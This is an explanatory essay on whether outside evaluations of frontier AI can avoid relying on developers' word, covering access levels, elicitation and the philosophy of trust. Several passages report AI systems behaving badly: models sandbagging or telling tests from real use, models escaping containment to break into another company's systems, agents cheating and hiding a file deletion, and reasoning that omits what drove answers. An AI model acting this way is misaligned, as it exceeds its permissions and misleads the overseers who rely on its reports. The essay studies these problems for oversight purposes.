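# Can outside evaluations of AI systems be independent of trust in the developer?

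## What an outside evaluation is and where it relies on someone's word

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold up. Developers, the companies that train these systems, run many evaluations themselves. They also bring in outside evaluators, people or organisations that they neither own nor run, to test their systems or examine their practices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research are private outside evaluators, while the UK's AI Security Institute does similar work as part of the government. The public often learns of their findings second-hand, from a few lines in the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.

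A developer knows its own system better than an outsider does, but it also has a product to sell. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says that companies assessing themselves benefit from access to the relevant material but may be more forgiving than an outsider would be. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, lists three uses for outside assessors: confirming the developer's tests, testing the same safety claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Supplying expertise or staff is closer to contract work than to a check on the developer.

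Outside evaluators have usually tested models by agreement with the developer, shortly before a release, through an external interface. They can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs (black-box access). Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that, in their published safety frameworks, developers promise such tests only "as appropriate" or "when available and feasible".

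An outside evaluator needs the developer for access, for facts about the system and often for permission to publish. An assurance is a statement a developer makes about its own system for others to believe, and an outside evaluation is meant to give the public something firmer. Trust here means relying on another's word or goodwill without being able to check it oneself. Whether an evaluation succeeds, or only moves the public's trust from the developer to the evaluator, depends on how much of the work someone can check.

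### Evaluation, verification and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. The result is typically a measurement, such as the share of hacking tasks that a model completes.

Verification means finding out whether a specific claim is true, by a procedure that does not assume the claimant is honest. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a figure for the computing power used in training. An evaluator might be able to verify the figure by calculating it from records that the developer could not have altered, but not by asking the developer to repeat it.

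An audit is broader than an evaluation or a verification. The auditor examines a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, usually with access to non-public information, and may evaluate some things and verify others. In a financial audit, for example, an accountant reads the company's books and not just its annual report. Brundage and colleagues describe a demanding kind of audit for the most advanced AI, covering whole companies as well as single models. They wrote that it did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although a few engagements had come close. Most of what developers' safety reports describe as outside testing is evaluation in the narrower sense.

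Such an evaluation follows a fairly standard series of steps, set out in *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. The evaluator first decides which ability to measure and why. They then choose tasks that can represent that ability, decide how to present them to the model and which tools to give it, run the model on each task (often several times) and score the results. A computer program can mark multiple-choice answers. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use a second AI model to grade against a written scheme. They should compare its marks with those of human graders on a sample.

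Other methods need more human labour. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers the institute's first year or so, describes experts probing a model by hand for weaknesses, and studies that compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. It also describes "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden inside a target computer system. The institute expected to run automated tests within a few days, but to need several weeks for the most thorough work.

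### Why developers learn about their models by testing them

Programmers can usually point to the lines of ordinary software that produce a given behaviour. Nobody can do this in general for a large AI model, because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. This process produces the patterns that the finished model uses to recognise a face or continue a sentence. Engineers choose the data, the overall architecture and what counts as a good answer, but they do not design the working parts one by one.

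Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that with an AI system, "you're sort of growing it." Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher, made a similar comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), saying that a gardener can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work."

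Developers therefore learn what a model can do largely by giving it tasks and watching what it does. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to read the network's internal numbers directly. Their early work explained how models represent some concepts and carry out certain simple tasks, which is progress but well short of a full account of how a model works. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, wrote in September 2026 that checking whether models hold to their intended goals was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques.

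Even an honest developer can be wrong about its own model, so honesty alone does not make its claims reliable. The outside evaluator is not much better placed. It has no design document to check the model against, so it must infer from a sample of the model's behaviour how the model will behave in situations that nobody tried. The AI Security Institute judged the science too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that the risks are not necessarily low when testers identify none.

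### Six points of reliance behind one sentence

Suppose that a developer's safety report on a new model contains this (invented) sentence: "Outside evaluators found no dangerous capability." It may be perfectly true. A reader who takes it as a reason to feel safe, however, has accepted a good deal more than the words themselves. A point of reliance is a step in an evaluation at which someone must take another party's word, and this sentence rests on six of them:

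1. The evaluators saw enough of the system to find a dangerous capability if it had one.
2. The model, when tested, showed what it can do.
3. The model that the evaluators tested is the model now in use, and they computed the score as described.
4. The company's internal practices are as the company says.
5. The evaluators were free to report bad news.
6. The reader has received the evidence, and not only a verdict.

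The reassurance holds only if all six do. If a reader were 90% sure of each, and the six were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. They are surely not independent, because a developer that would swap in a weaker model for testing would probably also slant its account of its own practices. Failures are therefore likely to occur together, which makes the joint probability somewhat higher than 53% but also means that discovering one failure should lower a reader's confidence in the rest.

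**Whether the evaluators saw enough.** Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators get only black-box access, while a select few get early or privileged access. Wider access could mean, for instance, letting the evaluator inspect the model's internal numbers or read its intermediate reasoning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that wider access makes evaluations more rigorous and reduces false negatives, the cases in which a dangerous capability exists and the test misses it. The time spent testing also matters, because evaluators can report that they "found no dangerous capability" after three days of automated questions or after six weeks of expert probing, and the reader cannot tell which from those words.

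A poor result may mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators did too little to bring out its abilities. Bringing them out, which evaluators call elicitation, can involve better prompts, software tools, extra training and more computation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget tried. In such a case the score is a lower bound on the model's ability, as OpenAI concludes, and it is misleading to report it as an upper limit.

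The model's behaviour can also distort the results. It may refuse a task because of its safeguards, which doesn't show whether it could do the task. Or it may deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so an evaluator can no longer assume that a model will behave the same way in real use as it did in the test.

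The model that a developer gives an outside evaluator may differ from the one the public uses. It may be a version saved before release, a variant without the usual refusals, or occasionally a more advanced internal model. There are often good reasons for the difference. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that some outside cybersecurity tests deliberately use lowered safeguards to measure the model's underlying ability. But readers then need to know how the tested version relates to the public one, and the evaluator may have only the developer's description to go on. An evaluator using an external interface sees the text that a server returns, not the model file that produced it.

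A provider acting in good faith may still serve a model in a degraded state, for example because of compression or a configuration error. NAAIMES warns that evaluators may struggle to detect this from overall results, and suggests checking whether early results roughly match the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations. This is a sensible way to catch accidents, but when only the developer's scores are available, evaluators are relying on the developer's word to check their test of its model.

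An evaluation can produce a misleading score even when it tests the right model. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the initial results suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and once METR discounted these, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. Someone who saw only the final score would have to trust that somebody had done this review. Scores also become outdated as developers update their models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should apply only to the version tested and that evaluators should reassess each update.

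A correct measurement of a model doesn't show whether its developer uses and guards the model the way it says it does. For example, it doesn't show whether anyone monitors the AI agents that work inside the company, or whether an intruder could copy the weights. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Charnock and colleagues treat the incident as a consequence of testing models mainly from outside, since the weakness was partly in OpenAI's own containment. Evaluators need to examine the company as well as the model to check such things, and some have begun to do so by working inside developers' offices.

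**Whether the evaluators could report bad news.** *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation partly by evaluators' freedom to use their own judgement and communicate what they find without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. Current arrangements often fall short of this. Kalkar and colleagues write that developers of the most advanced systems largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. The contracts are usually confidential. Even without censorship, an evaluator that depends on a developer for access to its next model has a reason to be careful about what it says about the present one. Developers can also choose which evaluators to mention. A developer that consulted four and mentioned only the two with good news could still print the invented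 sentence truthfully.

Readers have to take an evaluation's result on trust if the report doesn't give them the evidence. A report that evaluators found nothing "dangerous" means little unless it states the threshold for "dangerous" and describes the search. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers' safety reports often omit details of the method and sometimes don't name the evaluator. OpenAI recommends that reports specify the claim under test, the exact system, the tools and budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for distorted results. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government publication, recommends disclosing enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits.

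A more useful version of the sentence might be: "A named evaluator had a version without refusals for three weeks. It solved 4 of 40 network-attack tasks, against our threshold of 20, and its success rate was still rising at the largest budget." An expert could challenge that, but most readers would still need someone they had reason to believe to interpret it for them.

Most of these failures, including shallow access, weak elicitation, sandbagging and restrictions on publishing, make it more likely that a real danger goes unreported. Some have the opposite effect, such as the shortcuts in METR's test that made the model look more capable than it was, but the errors probably don't cancel out.

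All six points also raise the question of what happens when a developer declines to cooperate. Outside evaluation today depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies, as Kalkar and colleagues put it. An evaluator that works by invitation can complain about missing documents or publish a critical report, if its contract allows, but it cannot force the developer to hand over the documents or delay a release. That requires a public body with the power to compel access and act on findings. Legislators have started to build parts of such a system. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state recognise qualified evaluators but does not require any developer to use one. Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

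## Does checking remove trust or only move it?

A sceptic can object that the public gains nothing from outside evaluation. The evaluator is one more party whose word people have to take, and it learned much of what it knows from the developer. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Members of the public cannot assess for themselves a developer's claim that a model is safe enough to release.
2. An outside evaluator's report is testimony, so they must take it on the evaluator's word.
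3. The evaluator relies on the developer for access to the model and for facts about it.
4. Therefore the public's belief that the model is safe rests on trust in the developer.

The premises are all roughly true of outside evaluation today. The argument is weakest in a further assumption that its conclusion needs: if an evaluator relies on the developer for anything, a reader who relies on the evaluator has no better grounds for belief than the developer's word.

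Before AI evaluation existed, philosophers and sociologists had worked out most of this argument, and many of the replies to it, in writing about physics, stock markets and universities.

### Believing without having the evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. In his analysis, person A has evidence for a claim, and person B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig argues that B's belief in the claim is rational, even if B could not do the research, judge its quality or perhaps even understand it. Most readers of an AI safety report are in B's position. Hardwig points out that if such beliefs were irrational, most beliefs in any complex society would be too, and the problem would get worse as the society learned more.

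Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors that reported 47 rare events. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then split into five groups to analyse it. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. No single author could vouch for the whole result, but few people would say that its credibility depends only on trust in whichever physicist they happen to ask.

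The public's belief therefore isn't unreasonable just because the public can't assess a model. But Hardwig says that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence, and that passing a claim along doesn't strengthen it. The sceptic doesn't distinguish an evaluator that has run its own tests, and so has evidence, from one that rewords the developer's summary and only makes the chain longer.

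Hardwig also allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is covering for colleagues. He thinks such suspicions matter more to outsiders than to fellow experts, who can examine the arguments and will detect a colleague's bias. Experts can do this only if they see the evidence. Much of the evidence in AI evaluation is private, so Hardwig's case for deferring to experts is weaker there than in physics.

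### Choosing whom to believe

A reader can have good or bad reasons for accepting testimony. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asks how a layperson who cannot follow a technical dispute might choose between two experts. He suggests five kinds of evidence: how well each expert argues and answers the other, whether other experts agree, what examiners and accrediting bodies think of the two, their interests and biases, and how often each has been right before.

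Credentials don't yet help much in deciding whether to trust an AI evaluator, because governments have only begun to decide who counts as qualified. Conflicts of interest are easier to spot, at least when the evaluator discloses who pays it. Public disagreement between evaluators would also be useful, but it is difficult when only one of them has tested the model.

A track record is probably the best evidence in principle that an evaluator is reliable. In Goldman's example, someone who cannot calculate when an eclipse will happen can still see whether the astronomer predicted it correctly. Some findings about AI can be checked in the same way. If an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards are easy to get round, and users get round them within days of the release, anyone can see that the report was right. But if an evaluator reports that a model cannot help someone build a biological weapon,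 nothing visible will happen if the report is true, and perhaps nothing for years if it is false. So evaluators can most easily build a record on the claims that matter least. That record gives readers some reason to trust them on the other claims, although being good at the first kind of test doesn't guarantee being good at the second.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill addresses the question more generally in her 2002 Reith Lectures, in a passage reproduced by the University of Cambridge. She accepts that elaborate measures against betrayal must in the end depend on trust, and that there is no complete answer to the old question of who will guard the guardians. In her view, people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete, and the useful question is what evidence they need to place it well. She denies that all trust is equally blind. A reader who believes an evaluator with published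 methods and a history of unwelcome findings has better grounds for trust than one who believes a press release, even though both are relying on someone's word.

The reader also needs more than honesty from an evaluator. Koskinen (2023) explains in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that many philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance, since someone we trust can betray us, while something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. An honest evaluator may still test a model poorly, and evidence of good character would not reveal this.

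### What the evaluator takes from the developer

Evaluators do rely on developers, but the sceptic doesn't distinguish between the things evaluators rely on developers for. For example, a food inspector relies on a restaurant's owner to unlock the kitchen, and perhaps to confirm that it is the one where the staff cook customers' meals. But the inspector doesn't rely on the owner for the temperature of the fridge, because the inspector measures it with their own thermometer.

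A developer could give evaluators a weaker model than the one it releases, much as a restaurant owner could keep a spotless second kitchen for inspections. Even careful measurements could then be irrelevant to the model that people use. So the evaluator still has to trust the developer, and one false statement can be enough to invalidate the result. But the evaluator now relies on a narrow claim ("this is the model we are releasing") instead of a broad one ("our model is safe"). Records or former employees might show whether the narrow claim is true, and it is easier to punish a company for lying about it than for having been too optimistic about safety.

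Ending the chain at the developer has a second problem. Hardwig required that someone at the end have the evidence, but developers don't fully understand their own models. Koskinen discusses this difficulty for scientists who use AI. As she reconstructs the usual view, scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand if someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. For many AI systems, there is no such person. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how science that depends on these systems is justified.

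This makes the developer's word less reliable than the sceptic's argument implies, but it also helps outside evaluators. Much of the evidence about what a model can do comes from testing, so a competent outsider with enough access can produce it too.

The AI systems that evaluators use to grade a model's answers raise a similar difficulty. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) extend Hardwig's analysis to systems that gather and judge information. These Google researchers propose that people should trust such a system only if it demonstrates competence, if others can show when its claims are false, and if it behaves as a conscientious inquirer would. Evaluators usually compare an AI grader with human graders, which is a modest test of competence. On Koskinen's account, passing that test would not be enough for trust in the full sense,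 because an AI grader cannot take responsibility for a mistake and the evaluator who chose it has to.

### How much a doubtful report is worth

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when a reader is unsure whether an evaluator did any real checking. Suppose the reader initially sees a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a real outside test passes 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the test would pass 760 of the 800 safe ones and 40 of the 200 dangerous ones. Of the 800 models that pass, 40 are dangerous, so a pass on a real test lowers the reader's estimate of the risk from 20% to 5%.

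Now suppose the reader thinks the developer would call its model safe in any case, and that there is a 50% chance the report merely repeats what the developer told the evaluator. Of the 200 dangerous models, 100 would receive a copied report and 20 of the other 100 would pass a real test, making 120 favourable reports. Of the 800 safe models, 400 would receive a copied report and 380 of the others would pass, making 780. So 120 of the 900 models with favourable reports are dangerous, and a favourable report lowers the reader's estimate of the risk only to 13.3%.

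A second evaluator then also reports a pass. If the two evaluators have separate sources, so that whether one copied the developer is independent of whether the other did, the risk falls to 8.6%. If they share a source, so that either both reports are copies or neither is, the risk falls only to 12.0%.

| What the reader has seen | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No report | 20% |
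| One pass, certainly from a real test | 5% |
| One pass, with a 50% chance that it repeats the developer | 13.3% |
| Two such passes from separate sources | 8.6% |
| Two such passes from a shared source | 12.0% |

The sceptic's conclusion would leave the reader at 20% throughout, which is correct only if every favourable report is certain to be a copy. A report that may well be worthless still carries some information, and how much depends on how likely it is that somebody did the test.

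More reports help much less when they share a source. Four passes in a row would bring the risk down to 3.5% if the sources were separate. With a shared source, a third pass lowers it to 11.9% and a fourth raises it slightly, to 12.1%. The risk rises because even safe models sometimes fail a real test, so a long run of passes starts to suggest copying. Goldman makes a related point about counting experts. If a follower would repeat a guru's opinion whatever it was, the follower's agreement adds no evidence to the guru's own opinion.

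An unfavourable report, by contrast, raises the reader's estimate of the risk to 80% whether or not they suspect copying, because a copied report would always be favourable. Suspicion of the developer is therefore a reason to discount evaluators' reassurances, but not their warnings.

Besides the developer's constant optimism, these figures assume that the reader knows how often the test passes safe and dangerous models. Nobody knows these rates precisely for real AI systems. The figures also assume that copied reports are equally likely for safe and dangerous models, but a developer with something to hide would presumably try harder to control the report. If the chance of copying were 80% for dangerous models and still 50% for safe ones, a single pass would lower the risk only to 17.7%. Finally, the example assumes that two real tests make their mistakes independently. Two honest teams that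 used the same weak methods would probably miss the same danger, so the figure of 8.6% is optimistic.

### Who checks the checkers

The reader needs some basis for the 50% estimate. Another body could inspect the evaluators, but then the reader would also need an estimate for the inspectors. Hardwig made the same point about patients who ask one doctor to recommend another. He wrote that such a patient has only "extended and refined" the reliance on experts.

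The sociologist Susan Shapiro, in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987), studied this regress in business and public life. People depend on strangers who know more than they do, work out of their sight and act for many clients at once. Investors, for instance, cannot all read a company's books, because that would reveal trade secrets to its competitors, so they rely on auditors. Societies protect people who depend on strangers with what Shapiro calls guardians of trust, such as inspectors, licensing bodies, rating firms and insurers. But guardians also know more than the people they protect and work out of their sight, so they have much the same opportunities for abuse. Some swindlers even tried to get inspected, hoping for an incompetent or corrupt inspector, because a passing grade would attract customers. Shapiro asks, "So who guards the guardians?" and concludes that this protection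 also depends on trust.

Adding more guardians sometimes helps. Shapiro observes that when several overlap, one can catch what another misses. But she adds that when they depend on each other, a single failure can set off a chain of others. One of her examples is close to the case of the shared source. Issuers of risky new securities had begun buying payment guarantees from reputable insurers. Overworked credit analysts then gave the securities good ratings based on the insurer's reputation, without looking at the project itself. Investors saw both a guarantee and a rating, but the rating added little to the guarantee.

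Strict rules make it harder for experts to abuse trust, but they also stop experts from using the judgement people rely on them for. An AI evaluator bound to a fixed checklist would be easy to supervise but would probably be bad at finding dangers that nobody had listed.

Shapiro admits that she has described the system only in broad outline, and she doesn't conclude that it is about to collapse. She asks why people with so many chances to abuse trust so rarely take them. Reputation may be part of the answer. Lie-Panis (2026), in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, argues that reputation ends the regress because the community an institution serves watches the institution in turn. This is plausible where people can see whether the institution is doing its job. Neighbours may notice who harvests out of season, but few members of the public could tell that an AI evaluator had abandoned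 a test halfway through. Reputation would work better among evaluators and researchers if they could see each other's work.

A different worry is that checking may tell people very little. In *The Audit Society* (1999, first published 1997), Michael Power argues that the demands people place on audits are poorly matched to what audits can do. Organisations rearrange their work to make it auditable, which can distort the work. *In checking, we trust* (1997), the political scientist Vernon Bogdanor's review of the book in Times Higher Education, uses the example of research audits in British universities. These rewarded academics for publishing in prestigious journals, which gave them a reason to teach less, and tasks without a performance measure, such as organising conferences, lost their official value. An AI company whose auditors counted completed tests and signed policies would similarly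 have a reason to produce more of both, whether or not its models became safer.

Power's criticism would apply even to an evaluator fully independent of the developer, because independence makes a report more believable but doesn't make a poor test informative. In the invented example, a test that passed 95% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones would leave the risk at 20%, however honest and independent the tester.

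Power doesn't recommend checking everything, and thinks a society that did so is impossible to imagine. The book compares excessive auditing to four people who have to load trucks together and hire a fifth to watch them because they fear one of them will slack. They now have to pay the fifth person's wage, and someone might reasonably wonder whether that person can be trusted.

### Trusting an institution

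Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, accept that the public must rely on others and ask what would make that reliance reasonable. They point out that most people are subject to AI, often without noticing, rather than choosing it as they would a gadget. Members of the public cannot assess one system, let alone all of them. Knowles and Richards therefore argue that public trust in AI has to rest on the institutions around it.

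Such institutions need shared signs of what counts as trustworthy, so that a certificate means the same thing to everyone; norms with visible penalties for breaking them; and somebody with the power to enforce the rules. Knowles and Richards adapt these requirements from the sociologist Anthony Giddens. Expert auditors from outside the company would examine detailed documentation, and their decisions about particular systems would build up into something like case law. Members of the public wouldn't need to know how a system works, only that someone with the right skills, resources and authority had examined it. Knowles and Richards think that explaining a model's inner workings to the public could even reduce trust, by suggesting that people have to judge each system for themselves.

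This changes what the public is trusting. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) reviews 78 texts and distinguishes trust in the technology, in the organisation behind it and in the wider structures of laws and oversight. A person can think a developer entirely capable of lying and still believe its statement, because an auditor will probably catch a lie and a regulator will punish it. The sceptic's argument leaves out this kind of reason, which still relies on the developer's word but not on its goodwill.

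Power's book helps to explain a weakness in the proposal. The public would judge the institutions by visible signs such as certificates and well-publicised penalties, and an institution can display all of these while its auditors miss what matters. Knowles and Richards themselves warn that companies could use documentation to whitewash their systems. They also wrote that the public had good reason to distrust AI until such institutions existed. So their argument describes the conditions under which trust would be reasonable, but doesn't establish whether any particular country has met them.

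### Three meanings of "independent"

When people ask for evaluations that are independent of trust, they may be asking for any of three things.

An evaluation is independent of the developer's word if, even when the developer lies, it would reach the right answer or the deception would come to light. The sceptic's argument that this is impossible rests on how much evaluators now rely on developers, and that reliance can be reduced one fact at a time. Evaluators already measure some of a model's behaviour themselves, but they depend more on the developer to know which model they are testing and what happens inside the company.

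An evaluation is **independent of any single party's word** if no one party could mislead the public by lying alone. This standard is stricter because it covers each evaluator as well as the developer. It requires at least two sources of evidence that don't share a weak point. If the developer gave two evaluators a substitute model to test, both would be misled, even if they had no connection to each other. Even a good arrangement would not protect the public if all the parties colluded.

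For an evaluation to be independent of everyone's word, each reader would have to check the claim personally or hold a proof of it. O'Neill is right that people don't need trust where they have proof, and machine-checked proofs can establish some narrow facts about a test. But most readers would still have to take someone's word that the proof was sound and that the fact it established had much to do with safety.

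The argument shows only that the public must rely on someone's word. This follows from two premises, that the public cannot assess the claim and that it receives only testimony, and neither is about the developer. An expert with the full records and several free weeks could come closer to relying on no one's word on a single question, but only by accepting colleagues' answers to many others, as Hardwig's physicists did.

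## How much of the system the evaluator can see

An evaluator can independently check only what it has access to. Developers grant different levels of access, ranging from the product anyone can buy to the model's weights and the company's files. Each additional level lets the evaluator test some claims it would otherwise have to take on trust.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope and calls for giving evaluators controlled access to the model's internals. Developers have reason to hesitate, because the weights are among their most valuable property. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study, lists seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including model theft and stolen login details.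 It describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access out of caution and evaluators lack the information they need.

| Kind of access | What the evaluator can establish alone | What still rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the released system behaves on the evaluator's own tasks | What the model could do without safeguards, and what unreleased models can do |
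| Black-box access to an unreleased model | How that model behaves, before the public can use it | That the developer will release the same model |
| Version without safeguards | Much of the model's underlying ability | That the safeguards are fully off and nothing else has changed |
| Written reasoning | What the model wrote before it answered | That the text is complete, and that training did not teach the model to hide things |
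| White-box access | What these particular weights do, even after further training | That these are the weights in use, and how they came about |
| Training data and records | What the files contain | That the files are genuine and complete |

### Testing the public product

An outsider can learn a good deal about models that are already on sale. In early December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website. Part of the site compares how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

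OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large, but it might explain some of the smaller ones. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an error range of 1.2% to 7.8%, which barely excludes Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0%.

An evaluator can make this kind of comparison with only the access that developers sell to any customer. Readers have to rely on Gray Swan, which keeps its tasks private so that they stay out of training data. But a rival evaluator could write its own tasks, run them on the same public models to see whether the ranking holds, and publish the results without anyone's permission.

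Bad results from public testing are more conclusive than good ones. A single successful attack refutes the claim that a safeguard always holds. But if an agent never cheats in *n* independent runs, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that its true rate of cheating is below about 3/*n*, or 1% after 300 runs. That limit applies only to situations like those tested.

The public product also combines what the model can do with how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and a risk assessment needs to separate the two. When Gray Swan tried to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra, a single attempt got past the safeguards 2.9% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 77% chance (1 − 0.971⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly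 repeated attempts raise the chance of success. Getting past the safeguards also doesn't show whether the model's answer would help someone make a weapon.

### Before release and without safeguards

Early access lets an evaluator run its tests while the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute put it through simulated hacking exercises to see whether it would attack targets that were out of bounds. The institute turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

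After a release, evaluators can run some of the same tasks on the public version to check that it behaves like the version they tested. This check takes little effort and is probably underused. A mismatch could have an innocent explanation, such as a late update, but the developer would at least have to explain it. The comparison works less well when the evaluator tested a version without safeguards, because the two versions should then behave differently.

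The AI Security Institute's December 2026 test of network attacks depended on access that ordinary customers don't have. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers reviewed its security and did not deliberately add any way to break in. The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards and had them find an attack on their own. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. It adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a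 head start.

Only OpenAI could provide a version without these safeguards, because it controls the model. The institute did not have to trust OpenAI for its main finding, because it could see that the models had got in. If they had failed, the institute would have had to trust that OpenAI had fully disabled the safeguards, because a partly active safeguard could make a capable model look weak.

### The model's written reasoning

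Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often show customers only a summary of it, so an evaluator needs the developer's help to get the full text. That text may show, for example, whether an agent that deleted a colleague's file misunderstood its instructions or knew that the file was in use.

The reasoning is also text that the model produced, and it can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse. A plan to cheat in the reasoning is important evidence, but an evaluator learns less from not finding one.

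If the developer's training penalised the model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, the model may have learned to cheat without writing about it. The evaluator can't tell from the reasoning alone whether this happened.

### Inside the model

With white-box access, evaluators can study the calculations behind a model's answer. As the model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret directly, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They look at which texts activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it represents, such as flattery or a particular programming error. To test the interpretation, they can strengthen or suppress the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

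Access to the weights also makes evaluators less dependent on the developer's cooperation. They can train the refusals out of the model without asking the developer for a special version, and they can train it further on a task to see how much more it can do. Tlaie and Farrell describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any procedure on the model but can't copy the weights.

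For open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, anyone with enough computing power has white-box access after release. Four of the models in Gray Swan's comparison were open-weight, and Faisal reports that they cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. A sceptic could download those models, know exactly which version they were testing and investigate why they cheat. To do the same with the closed models, the sceptic would need the developer to grant access.

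### Training data and records

Evaluators can search the training data for the source of a behaviour or a suspiciously good score. A model that saw a test's questions during training may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Evaluators can also use company records to learn things they cannot learn from the model, such as whether the developer left an unwelcome internal test out of its report.

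The evaluator has to trust that the developer has handed over everything relevant. A search of nine-tenths of the training data can't establish what is in the remaining tenth. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that documents show intended designs, which can differ from what a company does in practice, and that a review of test methods on paper misses errors in how staff ran the tests. Rerunning the tests would catch some of these errors, but the forum says that doing so may require a near-identical version of the model and comprehensive documentation, which are often difficult to obtain.

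Records are harder to fake when an evaluator can compare several kinds. A false figure for computing power would have to match the training logs, the bills for the computers and what the engineers remember, so an evaluator who can also interview staff is much better able to detect it than one who only receives documents.

### A model with a hidden objective

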